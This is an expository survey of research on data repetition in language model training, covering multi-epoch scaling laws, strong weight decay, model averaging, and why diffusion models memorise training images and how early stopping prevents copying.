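Repeating data lets a model fit the same tokens more closely. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed that even a small share of repeated data can substantially raise test loss. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, some of them copies from a small subset, and varied the share of copies from 3% to 90%. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up 10% of the training tokens, the test loss of an 800-million-parameter model rose almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model.

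Repeating data did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero. A large subset repeated a few times and a tiny subset repeated many times both did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues called this "a strong double descent phenomenon", but with 10% repeated data the loss rose and then fell as the number of repeats increased. The test loss fell, rose and fell again during training only when 90% of the data was repeated. At 50%, it reached a long plateau instead of rising.

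Repeated data harmed copying more than general prediction. Copying was measured by the loss on a *Harry Potter* paragraph repeated 11 times. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, the worst number of repeats made some models copy as badly as models a third of their size, while their general test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict what followed it.

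All these models trained on the same number of tokens, which was too few for the large ones and far more than the small ones needed. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with training length proportional to model size, again with 10% repeated data. The hump remained, peaking at a loss 1.0% to 4.2% above that of training without repeats. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so even a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of computation. At 344 million parameters, the worst case only matched a run without repeats that used 67% of the computation.

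The most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to 155 for the one with 344 million. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that damage peaks when memorising the subset uses up a large part of the model's capacity. The newer figures make this doubtful. The most damaging subset for the larger model had 4.5 million tokens, and storing them, even at a generous 20 bits each, would take about 7% of the model's capacity by Morris and colleagues' estimate.

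Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the hump in linear regression. The outputs have no noise, but the features the model omits act as noise. Copies of one example all carry the same noise, so they give it more weight instead of averaging it out as separate examples would. With very many copies, the error in their formula peaks where the number of distinct copied examples equals the number of weights. This is the usual P = N threshold, applied to the copied examples alone. The language models' worst subsets had far fewer tokens than the models had parameters, so the regression explains the shape of the hump better than its location.

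### Several passes over a whole corpus

High-quality text is running short, so developers increasingly train for several epochs on the same corpus. The damage then grows smoothly. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs. They started from the loss expected if every token were fresh and added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, for R epochs, the penalty is

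c(R − 1)P/N,

where c is a constant fitted to the results. It has no peak at P = N, and Lovelace and colleagues say that their law does not capture double descent. A more flexible version, in which each extra epoch does more harm than the last, fitted better.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that nearly the same rule fitted a separate set of runs. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

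0.0203 × ((R − 1)P/N)^1.07.

Four epochs therefore raise the loss by about 0.006 with ten distinct tokens per parameter, and by about 0.066 with one. The runs ranged from 300 distinct tokens per parameter to about 0.3, so they crossed P = N, and one smooth curve fitted both sides. This doesn't rule out a peak under longer training, because a model is unlikely to fit its text exactly within 16 epochs.

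A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, and later epochs were worth less. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating each part of the corpus several times before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, so the damage does not depend only on P, N and R.

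Using extra computation to train a larger model can work better than using it for more epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, Lovelace and colleagues got a perplexity of 17.7 from 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and 20.4 from 700 million parameters and 10 epochs.

### Much stronger weight decay

Making a model larger eventually stops helping under the usual settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. They used the standard weight decay of 0.1 and chose the best number of epochs for each model size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters still had a higher test loss than the one with 600 million.

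They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size, and the loss fell at every increase in size.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the standard value. Kim and colleagues connect this to the theory of ridge regression, where the best penalty removes the double-descent peak. Their result is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that there was a peak to remove. Four model sizes are too few to locate a peak, and a rise between three and seven parameters per token could be ordinary overfitting.

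Other groups have confirmed the benefit of strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by retuning with strong weight decay. This also largely closed the gap between the model and diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and had seemed better suited to scarce data. The diffusion models improved less, from 3.60 with standard weight decay to 3.48 with the stronger setting.

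Strong weight decay worsens performance when data are plentiful. In Lovelace and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the repetition penalty by about 70% but increased the loss in single-epoch training. The best setting therefore depends on how often the text repeats.

Random changes to the input help too. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) investigates which changes of this kind reduce overfitting over many epochs.

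Averaging several models reduced the loss further. Kim and colleagues used fits to their results to estimate the lowest loss each method could reach on 200 million tokens. It was 3.75 for standard training, 3.43 for a single model with tuned weight decay, and 3.17 for an average of many large models, with the last two figures extrapolated to unlimited model size. In a more practical test, they trained one model with 300 million parameters on text generated by eight averaged models of that size. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly.

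The models that worked best when averaged were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each one overfitted more. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that averaging reduces the late rise in loss and makes the best stopping point later.

### Why an exact diffusion model copies its data

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the random noise added to an image. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in many small steps.

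With a finite training set, the best possible prediction has a simple formula. Given a noisy image x, the best guess at the clean one is a weighted average of all the training images xᵢ. When the noise has standard deviation s and the original image has hardly faded, the weights are proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²).

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only 0 and 1. For a noisy value of 0.4, the best guess of the original value is 0.475 when the noise has standard deviation s = 1, because both examples get similar weights. When s = 0.1, the weight on 0 is about 22,000 times the weight on 1, and the guess is 0.00005. As the noise shrinks, each step pulls the value towards the nearest training example, and generation ends at 0 or 1.

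The same happens with real images. A diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce its training images, unless their number is exponentially large in the number of pixels. Regression differs because an exact fit to the training examples does not determine the predictions between them, so the model can still predict well there.

### Good images first, copies later

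In practice, diffusion models produce new images because training stops long before it reaches this minimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when copying begins. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

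A network with 4 million parameters began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it trained on. Memorisation began after roughly 300N steps, where N is the number of photographs, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. The period in which the network makes good new images therefore grows linearly with N. By these figures, memorisation starts before the images are good if there are fewer than about 330 photographs.

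Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay grew in proportion to N even when they used the whole training set at every step. Each image was then used equally often whatever the value of N, so the longer delay was not caused by showing each one less often.

They attribute this to the network learning smooth patterns first. The smooth part of the best prediction is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the sharp part depends on the particular photographs. They derived the same two stages in a model with fixed random features, where the time to learn general patterns does not depend on N but the time to learn patterns specific to the training set grows with N. B-spline KANs may lack this protection, since Wang and colleagues found that a single layer has little tendency to learn smooth patterns first.

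Doubling the network's width roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and halved the training time to both good images and memorisation. At least between 1 and 16 million parameters, a larger network therefore does not need a larger training set to produce good images before it starts copying, but its training does need to stop earlier.

For a given P, there is also a threshold in N above which the network cannot memorise its training set however long it trains. In the random-feature model, the threshold is N = P. For the face networks, Bonnaire and colleagues mapped the boundary only at fixed training times, and it moved to larger N as training continued. They report no peak in test loss at the boundary. Below it, test loss rose as the networks began to memorise, with no second descent.

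Stopping training early prevents the copying, and more training images make it easier to choose when to stop. The exact times will differ in other systems. Most diffusion models are trained with the optimiser Adam. When Bonnaire and colleagues tried it on artificial data, training went through the same two stages in far fewer steps.
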